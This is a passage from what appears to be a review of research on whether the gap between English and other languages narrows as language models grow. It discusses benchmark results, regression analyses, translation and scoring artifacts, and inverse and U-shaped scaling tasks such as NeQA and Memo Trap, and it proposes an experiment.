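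Gaps between regional varieties of English changed differently. Held and colleagues compared other varieties with US English, using written texts from the International Corpus of English, which samples each country's English in the same way. With every tenfold increase in computation, the gap narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canadian English and hardly changed for Singaporean English. It widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigerian English and by 0.5 to 0.9 points for Sri Lankan English.

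Across ten countries, the gap tended to close faster where more English speakers had been online when the texts were collected (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84). That fits the idea that models improve faster on a variety when they have seen more of it, although the sample is small.

Held and colleagues also varied model size and training text separately. Enlarging the model while keeping the text fixed changed the gaps in much the same way as before. Adding text to a model with 40 million parameters improved every variety but left the gaps almost unchanged. The model may have been too small to learn the differences between varieties.

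These are all varieties of one language, with the same script and most of the same vocabulary, so the results are not evidence about Hindi or Swahili. The method could still work for those languages, because changing the unit of loss would change g but not the exponent. The missing loss floor is a bigger problem, because if two languages have different floors, the ratio of their losses eventually settles at the ratio of the floors, regardless of the exponent.

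### The same questions in 91 languages and in English

The widest comparison between English and other languages uses test scores instead of loss. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university and professional exams in 86 countries. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translated each question into English, so a model's score on the original questions can be compared with its score on the translations.

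Many of the questions depend on local laws, history or customs, so the researchers studied the effect of model size using only region-agnostic questions, such as math and physics problems, whose answers are the same everywhere. The next table gives the scores for the five open model families that have more than one size in the main results. The last column gives the gap in log-odds, the scale on which two equally steep score curves stay the same distance apart.

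| Model | Original language | English translation | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.6% | 58.8% | 9.2 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.3% | 66.5% | 6.2 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2% | 69.2% | 4.0 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 60.1% | 69.7% | 9.6 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 62.5% | 71.2% | 8.7 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.3% | 71.6% | 7.3 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 53.8% | 16.3 | 0.66 |
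| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7% | 66.8% | 10.1 | 0.43 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.8% | 56.3% | 16.5 | 0.67 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 50.0% | 63.0% | 13.0 | 0.53 |
| Apertus 8B | 39.7% | 48.9% | 9.2 | 0.37 |
| Apertus 70B | 41.4% | 50.6% | 9.2 | 0.37 |

The gap narrows with size in four of the five families, on both scales. Apertus is the exception, but its 70B model is barely better than its 8B model in either language, so there was little improvement that could have narrowed the gap.

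Yet Romanou and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable evidence that the gap narrows with size. They base this on a regression that predicts the log-odds of a correct answer:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁ log P + β₂c + β₃c log P + adjustments for family, language and question

P is the number of parameters, measured relative to the average model, and c is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. The estimate of β₂ is −0.371, so a model of average size does worse in the original language than in English. β₃ is the change in that gap as models grow, and a positive value means the gap narrows. The estimate of β₃ is +0.079, with a 95% interval from −0.214 to +0.447.

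The interval is too wide to settle the question. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm, but even with base 10, which gives the narrower range, the interval extends from the gap growing by more than half to the gap disappearing when model size increases tenfold. The regression neither confirms nor contradicts the narrowing in the table.

The choice of models probably also weakens the trend. The regression includes models as small as 0.27 billion parameters, which the main results leave out. Models that small would mostly be guessing in both languages, so they would show almost no gap. As models grew, the gap would first widen and then close, as in the earlier example of two curves separated by a constant delay. A regression with a single straight-line trend averages these two phases together.

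Guessing also affects the log-odds. Llama 3.1 8B scores 37.5% in the original languages, where guessing alone would score about 25%. After removing the guessing floor, the Llama gap falls from 1.14 at 8B to 0.54 at 70B, a much larger drop than the uncorrected one from 0.66 to 0.43. The regression doesn't remove that floor, so it understates the gap in weak models. It also fits a single trend in the gap for all model families, although the table shows large differences between Gemma 3 and Apertus.

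Most of the model families in the table have only two sizes, and models within a family can differ in more than size. The table is reasonable evidence that the gap usually narrows, but not a good basis for estimating how fast.

### Why some models do better in the original language

On region-agnostic questions, the strongest models that Romanou and colleagues tested scored higher in the original languages than in English, reversing the usual gap. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.1% in the original languages and 75.5% in English. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% and 76.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77.0% and 76.0%. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini still did slightly better in English.

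It's hard to see why a physics question would be easier in Amharic than in English, so faulty translations are a plausible cause. The researchers did not have people check every translation. Language and linguistics is also the largest subject in the benchmark, with 28,000 questions, and a question about spelling or grammar may make no sense once translated. Wrong labels could contribute too. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into categories and agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time, so it probably labeled some questions about local knowledge as region-agnostic.

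If about 10% of the translations were unusable, they could account for the whole reversal for Gemini 3.5 Flash. This estimate assumes that models can only guess on unusable translations, scoring 0.25 on average. If a fraction e of the translations is unusable, a model that would otherwise match its English score p loses e × (p − 0.25).

Bad translations into English lower strong models' English scores more, because weak models would have missed many of those questions anyway. This can make the gap seem to narrow as models grow. If 10% of the translations were unusable, the English score would drop by about 3.8 points for Gemma 3 4B and 4.9 points for Gemma 3 27B, which would explain only about 1 point of the 5.2-point narrowing between them. Because translation errors lower the English score, a measured gap of zero on this benchmark doesn't prove equal ability.

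Models have a better reason to do well in the original language when a question is about a particular region, because the relevant facts may appear mainly in local sources. On these questions, all four commercial models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the original language, but most of the open models scored higher in English. Translation errors presumably also affect these scores, and the researchers don't separate their effect from that of local knowledge.

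A model can have a small gap and still do poorly in both languages. Between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the gap on questions about local culture and practices shrank from 5.9 points to 0.3, but the larger model still scored only about 45% in either language. For 34% of the region-specific facts tested in the Ghanaian questions and 30% in the Nigerian ones, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either the original language or English.

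Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94% in Turkish, 92% in Gujarati and 84% in Telugu, but 45% in Ewe and 23% in Oromo, which is no better than guessing. Each language has its own exams, so these differences partly reflect how hard the questions are, and Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing languages this way. Some scores may also reflect faulty questions or answers. For example, the best score in Galician, a close relative of Portuguese, was only 32%.

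### How answer formats can reverse the trend

Answer formats, which lower models' scores more in Marathi than in German, can also distort the apparent effect of model size. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models on eight English benchmarks and their Bengali translations. They scored the answers both by exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it starts with the expected text, and by having a language model judge whether the answer means the same as the correct one. The table gives the results for the standard instruction-following models, leaving out a second Llama 70B model with similar judge scores.

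| Model | English, judge | Bengali, judge | Gap in points, judge | Gap in points, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7% | 35.3% | 30.4 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9% | 49.6% | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 32.8% | 29.9 | 5.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.6% | 68.1% | 12.5 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.3% | 49.0% | 30.3 | 34.8 |
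| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.6% | 76.7% | 8.9 | 29.5 |

From the smaller Mistral model to the larger one, the gap between English and Bengali more than triples with exact matching but falls by more than half with the judge. The smaller model gave over 70% of its answers in the wrong format in both languages, so its exact-match scores were very low in both, which left little room for a gap. Qwen 2.5 72B used the wrong format for 25% of its answers in Bengali but only 1% in English, so most of its apparent gap came from formatting.

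The judge's scores are some of the clearest evidence that the gap narrows as models grow. In all three families, the gap between Bengali and English roughly halves even in log-odds, from 1.2–1.4 in the smallest model to 0.6–0.7 in the largest. It would have stayed the same if Bengali had trailed English by a constant delay, so Bengali seems to improve faster than English over this range. The log-odds are approximate because the averages combine tests with different guessing rates.

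Individual figures in the table are less reliable than the overall trend. On math problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 35 points higher in Bengali than in English, which suggests a fault in the evaluation. Excluding those problems widens its overall gap from 17.3 points to 23.9. The judge was also unreliable on HellaSwag, and nobody has checked all the translations. On MMLU, the set of exam-style questions, the gap averaged about 21 points and varied little between models, so the narrowing came mostly from the other benchmarks.

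### How errors in a benchmark can reverse it too

The corrections that Peter and colleagues made to MGSM's math questions and answer-reading program also change the apparent effect of model size on the gap to English. The next table compares smaller and larger models from the same developers, with the gap averaged over the other ten languages.

| Model | Average gap before corrections, points | Average gap after corrections, points |
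|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

With both the scoring program and the questions corrected, the larger Gemma model has the smaller gap to English. Before the corrections it had the larger gap, mainly because it often wrote its Bengali answers in Bengali numerals that the scoring program didn't convert properly. Fixing only the program raised its Bengali score from 45.2% to 86.4%, and fixing the questions as well raised it to 91.2%.

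The translation errors were often small. In one problem, "every second glass" costs 60% of the full price, but the German version applies the discount to "each additional glass", which changes the answer. Peter and colleagues also reworded 22 of the English questions, mostly because the original wording was ambiguous.

The near-zero gaps in the strongest models call for some caution. The researchers looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models got wrong, had Gemini retranslate those questions, and checked whether the models could then solve them. That procedure favors high scores in every language. The problems are also easy for these models, so a gap has little room to appear. The corrected Gemma results are more informative about scale because both models still make mistakes, but the results cover only two sizes.

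### Grammatical knowledge that small models can't express

A test can also miss knowledge that a model has. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested models' grammar in 101 languages using MultiBLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They compared the probabilities a model gave the two sentences in each pair, and also prompted it to pick the correct one.

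Models usually did better on the probability test. Chen and Jumelet call the difference the inarticulate gap. In the instruction-following version of Gemma 3, it depends on model size and on how much web text a language has:

| Languages | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven languages with the most text | 22.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 36 languages with the least text | 3.5 points | 4.7 points |

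The small model has learned much more of the grammar of English, Russian or Spanish than its answers to direct questions show. In the languages with the least text, it scores close to chance on both tests, so it has learned little of their grammar.

This affects any comparison of gaps across model sizes. At 1 billion parameters, the gap between these two groups of languages looks about 19 points smaller when the model is asked outright than it does on the probability test. At 27 billion, it looks about 1 point larger. A researcher who only asked outright would therefore see about 20 points of widening that don't appear on the probability test.

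The gap between the languages with the most text and those with the least is still large in the largest models. Before instruction training, Gemma 3 27B preferred the grammatical sentence over the ungrammatical one 98.6% of the time in the first group and 66.7% in the second. Guessing would give 50% in both. The second group includes ancient languages such as Gothic, and some of its languages have few test sentences.

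Low-resource languages may score lower partly because of how the test presents the sentences. Putting a short phrase in the target language before each sentence, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" for German, raised the average score. The improvement was largest in languages with little text and close to zero in those with the most.

### Size compared with reasoning

Many newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often add this ability alongside other changes. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* separates the effect of reasoning from that of size by comparing several families of open models at different sizes, with reasoning turned on or off where possible.

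A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a language's number of web pages raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.77. Making the model larger by one standard deviation lowered this advantage by 0.27, to about 0.50, and reasoning lowered it by 0.20. Size and reasoning both raised scores overall, but more so in languages with less text. The trend held when the researchers refitted the regression to models above or below various score thresholds, so it doesn't seem to come only from strong models reaching the top of the scale.

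Increasing model size doesn't reduce the disadvantage of languages whose grammar differs more from that of English. Reasoning appeared to reduce it a little, but the effect disappeared with a different regression.

Tokenization might explain why size doesn't help, because models in a family usually share a tokenizer, but neither study shows that it causes the gap in scores. Languages that differ more from English tend to be split into more tokens (a correlation of 0.8), but models that split a language into more tokens than other models did weren't clearly worse at it. In the Bengali results, the number of tokens per word was only weakly related to scores, even though a Bengali word takes 7.9 tokens on average with Llama 3's tokenizer and 4.0 with Mistral Small's. The extra tokens do mean that Bengali takes more compute to process.

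Bhowmik and colleagues also tested a Llama 70B model that DeepSeek had trained further in reasoning. By the judge's scores, its gap between English and Bengali was 5.7 points, compared with 9.5 and 10.0 for two ordinary Llama 70B models. Gaps in points tend to shrink as scores approach the maximum, and the reasoning model scored 93.5% in English. In log-odds, which allow for this, its gap was 0.68, slightly larger than the 0.59 and 0.62 of the ordinary models. In this case, reasoning seems to have improved both languages by about the same amount.

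### What later training does to the gap

After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions and do particular tasks, and much of this post-training is in English. It can damage what a model learned about other languages. Chen and Jumelet measured the damage as the share of a model's above-chance grammar score that post-training removes:

loss of grammar = (score before − score after)/(score before − 50%)

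In Gemma 3 27B, post-training cost English 3.0 points and Hebrew 7.9. English therefore lost 6% of its above-chance score and Hebrew 19%.

Larger Gemma models lost less after post-training. In the languages with the most text, the loss fell from 23% at 1 billion parameters to 7% at 27 billion. In the languages with the least, it fell from 36% at 1 billion to 12% at 12 billion, then rose to 21% at 27 billion, though that increase is within the margin of error. Post-training therefore tends to widen the gap between languages, and using a larger model only partly prevents this.

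The training recipe seems to matter more than model size. The average loss was 31% in Gemma 4 31B but only 1.4% in TinyAya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. Some of the measured loss may come from the test, because the researchers scored the original models on plain sentences and the post-trained ones on sentences in a chat format.

Post-training in several languages can help. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) did 220 fine-tuning runs across five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on math problems and on choosing the right software command for a user's request. The training examples were translations of one another, and each language in a mixture had the same number of examples.

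Adding a second language to English training data raised the median score in that language by 8.4 points on math and 9.3 points on software commands. It also raised scores in languages outside the mixture, by 1.6 points on math and 3.4 on software commands, and in English, by 3.4 and 0.9 points. As the mixtures grew to ten languages, scores in low-resource languages kept improving while those in high-resource languages leveled off, so the gap between them narrowed.

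The smallest model showed the clearest sign of interference. On software commands, the 0.6-billion-parameter model improved as languages were added, up to four or five, and then got slightly worse. The larger models did not decline, which fits the idea that a small model runs out of capacity first.

Each new language added thousands of training examples, so these gains don't come only from a greater variety of languages. A ten-language mixture had ten times as many examples as English alone. Dhaliwal and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving, but they didn't compare the multilingual models with one trained on as many distinct English examples. A regression over all their results links a tenfold increase in model size to a gain of about 30 points, including the test language in training to about 9, and going from one language to ten to about 4. The regression assumes the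 last two gains are the same at every model size, so it doesn't show whether larger models benefit more from multilingual post-training.

### Separating size from newer data and training

Comparing a small older model with a large newer one can't isolate the effect of size, because developers change the training data, tokenizer and post-training between versions. Even comparisons within a family can have this problem. The smallest Llama model in the Bengali study comes from a later release than the 8B model, and the two Mistral models have different tokenizers. Romanou and colleagues' regression includes both a first-generation 7B model and Gemma 3 models in the Gemma family.

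Comparing models with nearly equal English scores shows how much these other factors matter. On region-agnostic questions, Gemma 3 12B scored 66.5% in English and 60.3% in the original languages, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 66.8% and 56.7%. Gemma's gap was almost 4 points smaller, even though it has about a sixth of the parameters. Neither greater size nor a higher English score can explain its smaller gap.

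A newer model generation can also narrow the gap with little change in size. Gemma 4 31B had a gap of 1.2 points, compared with 4.0 for Gemma 3 27B. It scored 5.7 points higher than Gemma 3 in the original languages and 2.9 points higher in English. Part of that improvement may come from reasoning, which the researchers turned on for Gemma 4 but not for Gemma 3.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. Qwen 3.5 27B had a smaller gap than the older Qwen 3 32B (4.8 points compared with 7.3) because it scored 2.8 points lower in English. It was no better in the original languages.

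The makeup of the pretraining data is probably one of the main causes of these differences. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* includes some model families whose developers have published the makeup of their data. The average gap between English and the other languages was 41.7 points for OLMo 2 and 25.0 for OLMo 3, both trained on about 90% English, and 7.0 for EuroLLM, trained on about 50% English. The families differ in other ways too, and OLMo's gap shrank by about 17 points between generations even though the share of English stayed about the same.

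## Whether U-shaped and inverse scaling appear outside English

On a few English tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones (inverse scaling), or do worse and then recover (U-shaped scaling). Studies that measure the gap between English and another language usually assume that both scores rise with model size, even if one rises later. On these tasks, however, the gap could close because the English score fell. No published study appears to have tested one of these tasks in another language at enough model sizes to show whether scores also fall there, and at what sizes.

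### A contest for tasks that get worse with scale

Most of the English examples come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. The organizers tested the 99 entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some that entrants couldn't use and so couldn't tailor tasks to. Eleven tasks won third prizes, and none won a higher prize, mainly because none demonstrated serious enough real-world consequences. Human workers agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time, so faulty answer keys can't explain the falling scores.

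In Memo Trap, one of the winning tasks, the model has to give a famous quote a different ending, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models more often chose the memorized ending, "fonder". Another winner, NeQA, inserts "not" into ordinary quiz questions. When asked what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options, small models guessed and many larger ones chose "dog".

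### Partial recoveries in larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all eleven tasks on the three original sizes of Google's PaLM and on an added version with 1 billion parameters. The largest PaLM had about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, six had become U-shaped, and one improved at every step. These are the scores on the six U-shaped tasks:

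| Task | What the model must do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, whatever the outcome | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistake | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous quote a new ending | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
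| NeQA | Answer a negated question | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| Modus Tollens | Recognize a valid logical argument | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% |

McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. The same was true on Modus Tollens, but the smallest model's perfect score there means little because the right answer to every question is "Yes". The largest model beat the smallest only on Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. NeQA has 300 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points. PaLM's rise from 29% to 40% on NeQA is therefore probably real, but 40% is still worse than guessing.

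Adding one solved example to the prompt eliminated inverse scaling on all four remaining tasks. When the example also included the reasoning, the largest PaLM scored 89.0% on NeQA.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, solved several of the tasks. It scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect and nearly that on Modus Tollens, but on Memo Trap it did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model. Negation still causes errors in much newer models, despite years of scaling. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that when a question is negated, recent open and closed models repeat the answer to the original question in 37% to 71% of cases, such as naming Madrid when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The paper's benchmark differs from NeQA, so these figures don't extend NeQA's scaling curve.

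### The distractor account

Wei and colleagues suggest that each of these tasks contains an easier but wrong task, which they call a distractor. In NeQA, the distractor is answering the question as if "not" weren't there. A small model can do neither task, so it scores near chance. A mid-sized model has learned only the distractor, so it scores below chance. A large enough model does the real task, and its score recovers. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

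*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) tested negation by measuring two skills separately in GPT-3 models and a further-trained version of them. Accuracy on the original questions rose steadily with model size, while the ability to tell a negated question from the original stayed low and then rose sharply past a certain size.

A little algebra shows how these two skills can produce a U. Let q be a model's accuracy on the original two-option questions, and s the share of negated questions in which it registers the "not". Suppose it switches to the other option whenever it does, and that the two skills are independent. Then

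score = s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q) = ½ + (2s − 1)(q − ½)

While s is below 50%, the first bracket is negative, so better knowledge lowers the score. A model with q at 60% and s at 0% scores 40%. If q rises to 75% and s to 10%, the score drops to 30%. With q at 90% and s at 60%, the score rises to 58%.

The account also explains why the same task can have different curves. If a model family doesn't reach the turning point, its scores only fall, and if its smallest model is already past that point, its scores only rise. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger prompts moved the turning point to smaller models. GPT-3 showed inverse scaling with a plain prompt, U-shaped scaling with a hint, and steady improvement with worked examples. The researchers used only 100 questions, chosen from those that larger models answer better in their original form, so the pattern may be less clear on other questions.

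### Tests in other languages

Zhang and colleagues use only English questions and leave other languages to future work. Evidence from other languages is lacking, except possibly for Persian Idioms, a BIG-Bench task that Wei and colleagues list as an earlier example of U-shaped scaling. They reproduce a chart without the scores, and the task has no matching English version to show whether the dip has anything to do with Persian.

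TruthfulQA, which has had more attention, contains 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Larger models were less truthful in the original English tests. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had it professionally translated into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers from instruction-following models, scored by another language model trained for the purpose.

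| Language | Gemma 2, 9B to 27B | Llama 3, 8B to 70B | Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.9 to 84.0 | 66.2 to 75.9 | 71.0 to 79.1 |
| Spanish | 80.2 to 82.4 | 66.3 to 71.7 | 66.2 to 66.2 |
| Catalan | 78.2 to 78.0 | 65.5 to 69.2 | 61.2 to 62.7 |
| Galician | 76.7 to 77.8 | 57.9 to 68.7 | 55.6 to 66.0 |
| Basque | 68.1 to 73.1 | 47.4 to 51.7 | 40.6 to 49.8 |

The larger model is more truthful in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and the only drop is 0.2 points. That's evidence against inverse scaling between these sizes, even in Basque. But each family has just two sizes, which is too few to show a U-shaped curve. The smallest models are also large enough that truthfulness could have dipped and recovered at smaller sizes.

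Calvo Figueras and colleagues contrast their result with that of VeritasQA, which used a benchmark in English, Spanish, Catalan and Galician and did not find larger models more truthful. They suggest the results may differ because VeritasQA tested smaller models. That would fit a U-shape, but the two studies used different questions and models, so joining their results into one curve would be guesswork.

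A benchmark's scoring method can also create a trend across model sizes. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer. Before instruction training, Llama 3's truthfulness score in Spanish rose from 49.0% at 8 billion parameters to 59.1% at 70 billion, but the share of informative answers fell from 79.7% to 74.5%. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the larger model declining to answer more often.

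Results on negation are similarly incomplete. In *Negation*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) built two multilingual sets of paired examples that differ in negation and reported that larger models handle negation better. They tested whether models can judge if one text follows from another, which is a different task from answering a trick question. *mGPT* (2022) compared multilingual models with 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted text better in every language but did no better on other tasks, so the curve for those tasks is flat at best, and it is again based on only two model sizes.

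### When the best-known language does worse

The nearest evidence comes from translation. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) had six families of models translate TruthfulQA questions between English and German, French, Romanian and Russian. They counted the outputs that ended in a question mark, since a translated question should still be a question.

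On ordinary inputs, 90% to 93% of the outputs passed when the source was German, French, Romanian or Russian, but only 71% to 75% passed when it was English. The researchers conclude that models are more likely to answer an English question instead of translating it. They call this inverse scaling in training data, because the models did worse with English even though they were presumably trained on far more of it than of any other language. Most of the model families improved or stayed level on the same inputs as they grew, so this isn't inverse scaling in model size.

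The comparison has several problems. Two of the weaker model families, T5 and FLAN-T5, translated only out of English, which may have lowered those averages. But the difference is just as large for Russian (90.3% into English and 70.8% out of it), on which they weren't tested. The output language changes along with the source language, so some failures may come from difficulty writing Russian. Other scores are too high because some Llama 2 models just repeated the English question, which counted as a success. Developers also hadn't published how much text in each language most of these models had trained on, so we can't fit a curve.

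The result supports the distractor account's claim that models are more likely to follow a distractor in a language they handle well. It doesn't show whether sufficiently large models stop doing so.

Sun and Miceli-Barone also tried inputs containing an instruction that conflicted with the request to translate. On these, the performance of the chat versions of Llama 2 was U-shaped across 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The non-chat versions, given no examples, got worse with size when translating into English. So U-shaped and inverse scaling can both occur when the input isn't in English. But with three sizes, a U can only have its low point at the middle one, so we can't tell from this test whether the dip comes at a larger size in Romanian than in English.

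### What the distractor account predicts

If a model needs to be larger to learn the same skills in another language, the dip in a U-shaped curve should also come at a larger size. A model that has recovered in English could still be in the dip in Hindi, and making it somewhat larger could lower its Hindi score. This is an inference from the English results, and nobody has observed it.

The prediction depends on which skills require a larger model than they do in English. The next table applies the formula for negated questions to invented numbers. The English column continues the earlier example, and in the other columns one or both skills require a model ten times larger.

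| Parameters | English | Both skills delayed | Only question answering delayed | Only negation delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 40% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 billion | 30% | 40% | 42% | 25% |
| 100 billion | 58% | 30% | 55% | 18% |
| 1,000 billion | 95% | 58% | 90% | 59% |

If both skills develop late in the other language, the curve shifts to the right, and at 100 billion parameters the model has recovered in English but is at its worst in the other language. If only question answering is late, the dip is shallower and ends at about the same model size as in English. If only negation is late, the dip comes later and is deeper.

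Some evidence supports the milder case. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that six open models represent negation in largely the same way across English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. A change to a model's internal activity that adds or removes negation in one language also works in the others. If a model can use what it learned about "not" in English to process French, French may have no separate, later dip. However, all four languages have plenty of web text, and the study looked at translation, so the finding may not apply to trick questions in Yoruba.

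Sharing is less likely to help with Memo Trap, because the distractor is a memorized phrase in one language. McKenzie and colleagues cite research showing that larger models memorize more, and that models memorize repeated passages much more readily than passages seen once. A model should therefore need to be larger before a proverb that is rare in its training text misleads it. For a language with very little text, performance might never start to dip.

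### Three other bends

Other curves in multilingual research change direction for reasons unrelated to distractors. Longpre and colleagues fitted Hindi and Swahili curves that bend upward because training text repeats. The smallest model that Dhaliwal and colleagues tested on software commands improved and then got worse as they added training languages.

The third kind of bend appears during training, at a fixed model size. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens. On five of twelve tasks, including Memo Trap and both multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, scores fell as training went on, and fell faster in larger models. On Resisting Correction, only the largest model, which had been one of the best, got worse late in training.

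This also matters for the PaLM results. The 1-billion-parameter PaLM trained on 40 billion tokens, while the three larger models trained on 780 billion. On four of the six U-shaped tasks, including Memo Trap, most or all of the fall in score happens between the two smallest models, so some of it could come from longer training rather than greater size. The NeQA result is less open to this doubt because its score drops between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models, which trained on the same amount of text.

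### An experiment that would test the prediction

A proper test would need one family of models in at least six or seven sizes, all trained on the same multilingual mixture for the same number of tokens. The smallest model should score at chance and the largest should be well into the recovery. The models should be tested before instruction training, which can move the turning point. Every language in the test would need enough text for a single pass, because repeating text can also bend the curve.

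Experiments should vary a language's share of the training data separately from the language itself. For example, researchers could train one series of models with 10% Hindi and another with 1%, keeping everything else as similar as possible. If the dip comes at a larger model size in the second series, the cause is the amount of Hindi in the training data rather than Hindi grammar.

Some of the test questions would have to be rewritten for each language. NeQA's rule of adding "not" after "is" works only in English, so native speakers would have to write the negated versions. Memo Trap would need each language's own proverbs, since models are unlikely to have memorized a literal translation of an English one. TruthfulQA is the easiest to start with because *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) provides it in nine languages, including Chinese,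 Thai and Arabic, with translations that native speakers checked and the researchers corrected.

For negation, researchers should measure in each language a model's accuracy on the original questions, its ability to notice the negation, and its accuracy on the negated questions. The formula would then predict the third from the other two. With around 1,000 questions per language, each score would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, small enough to detect a 10-point dip easily.

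The main obstacle is compute, because PaLM's NeQA score was lowest at 62 billion parameters and recovered only in a larger model. Researchers could reduce the compute needed by giving models the same hint or worked example in every language, which should let smaller models show the recovery. They could also test only where scores start to fall. In two of the model series in the contest, NeQA scores began to drop at around 7 billion parameters, so models of up to about 30 billion might be enough to show whether the drop begins later in Hindi.
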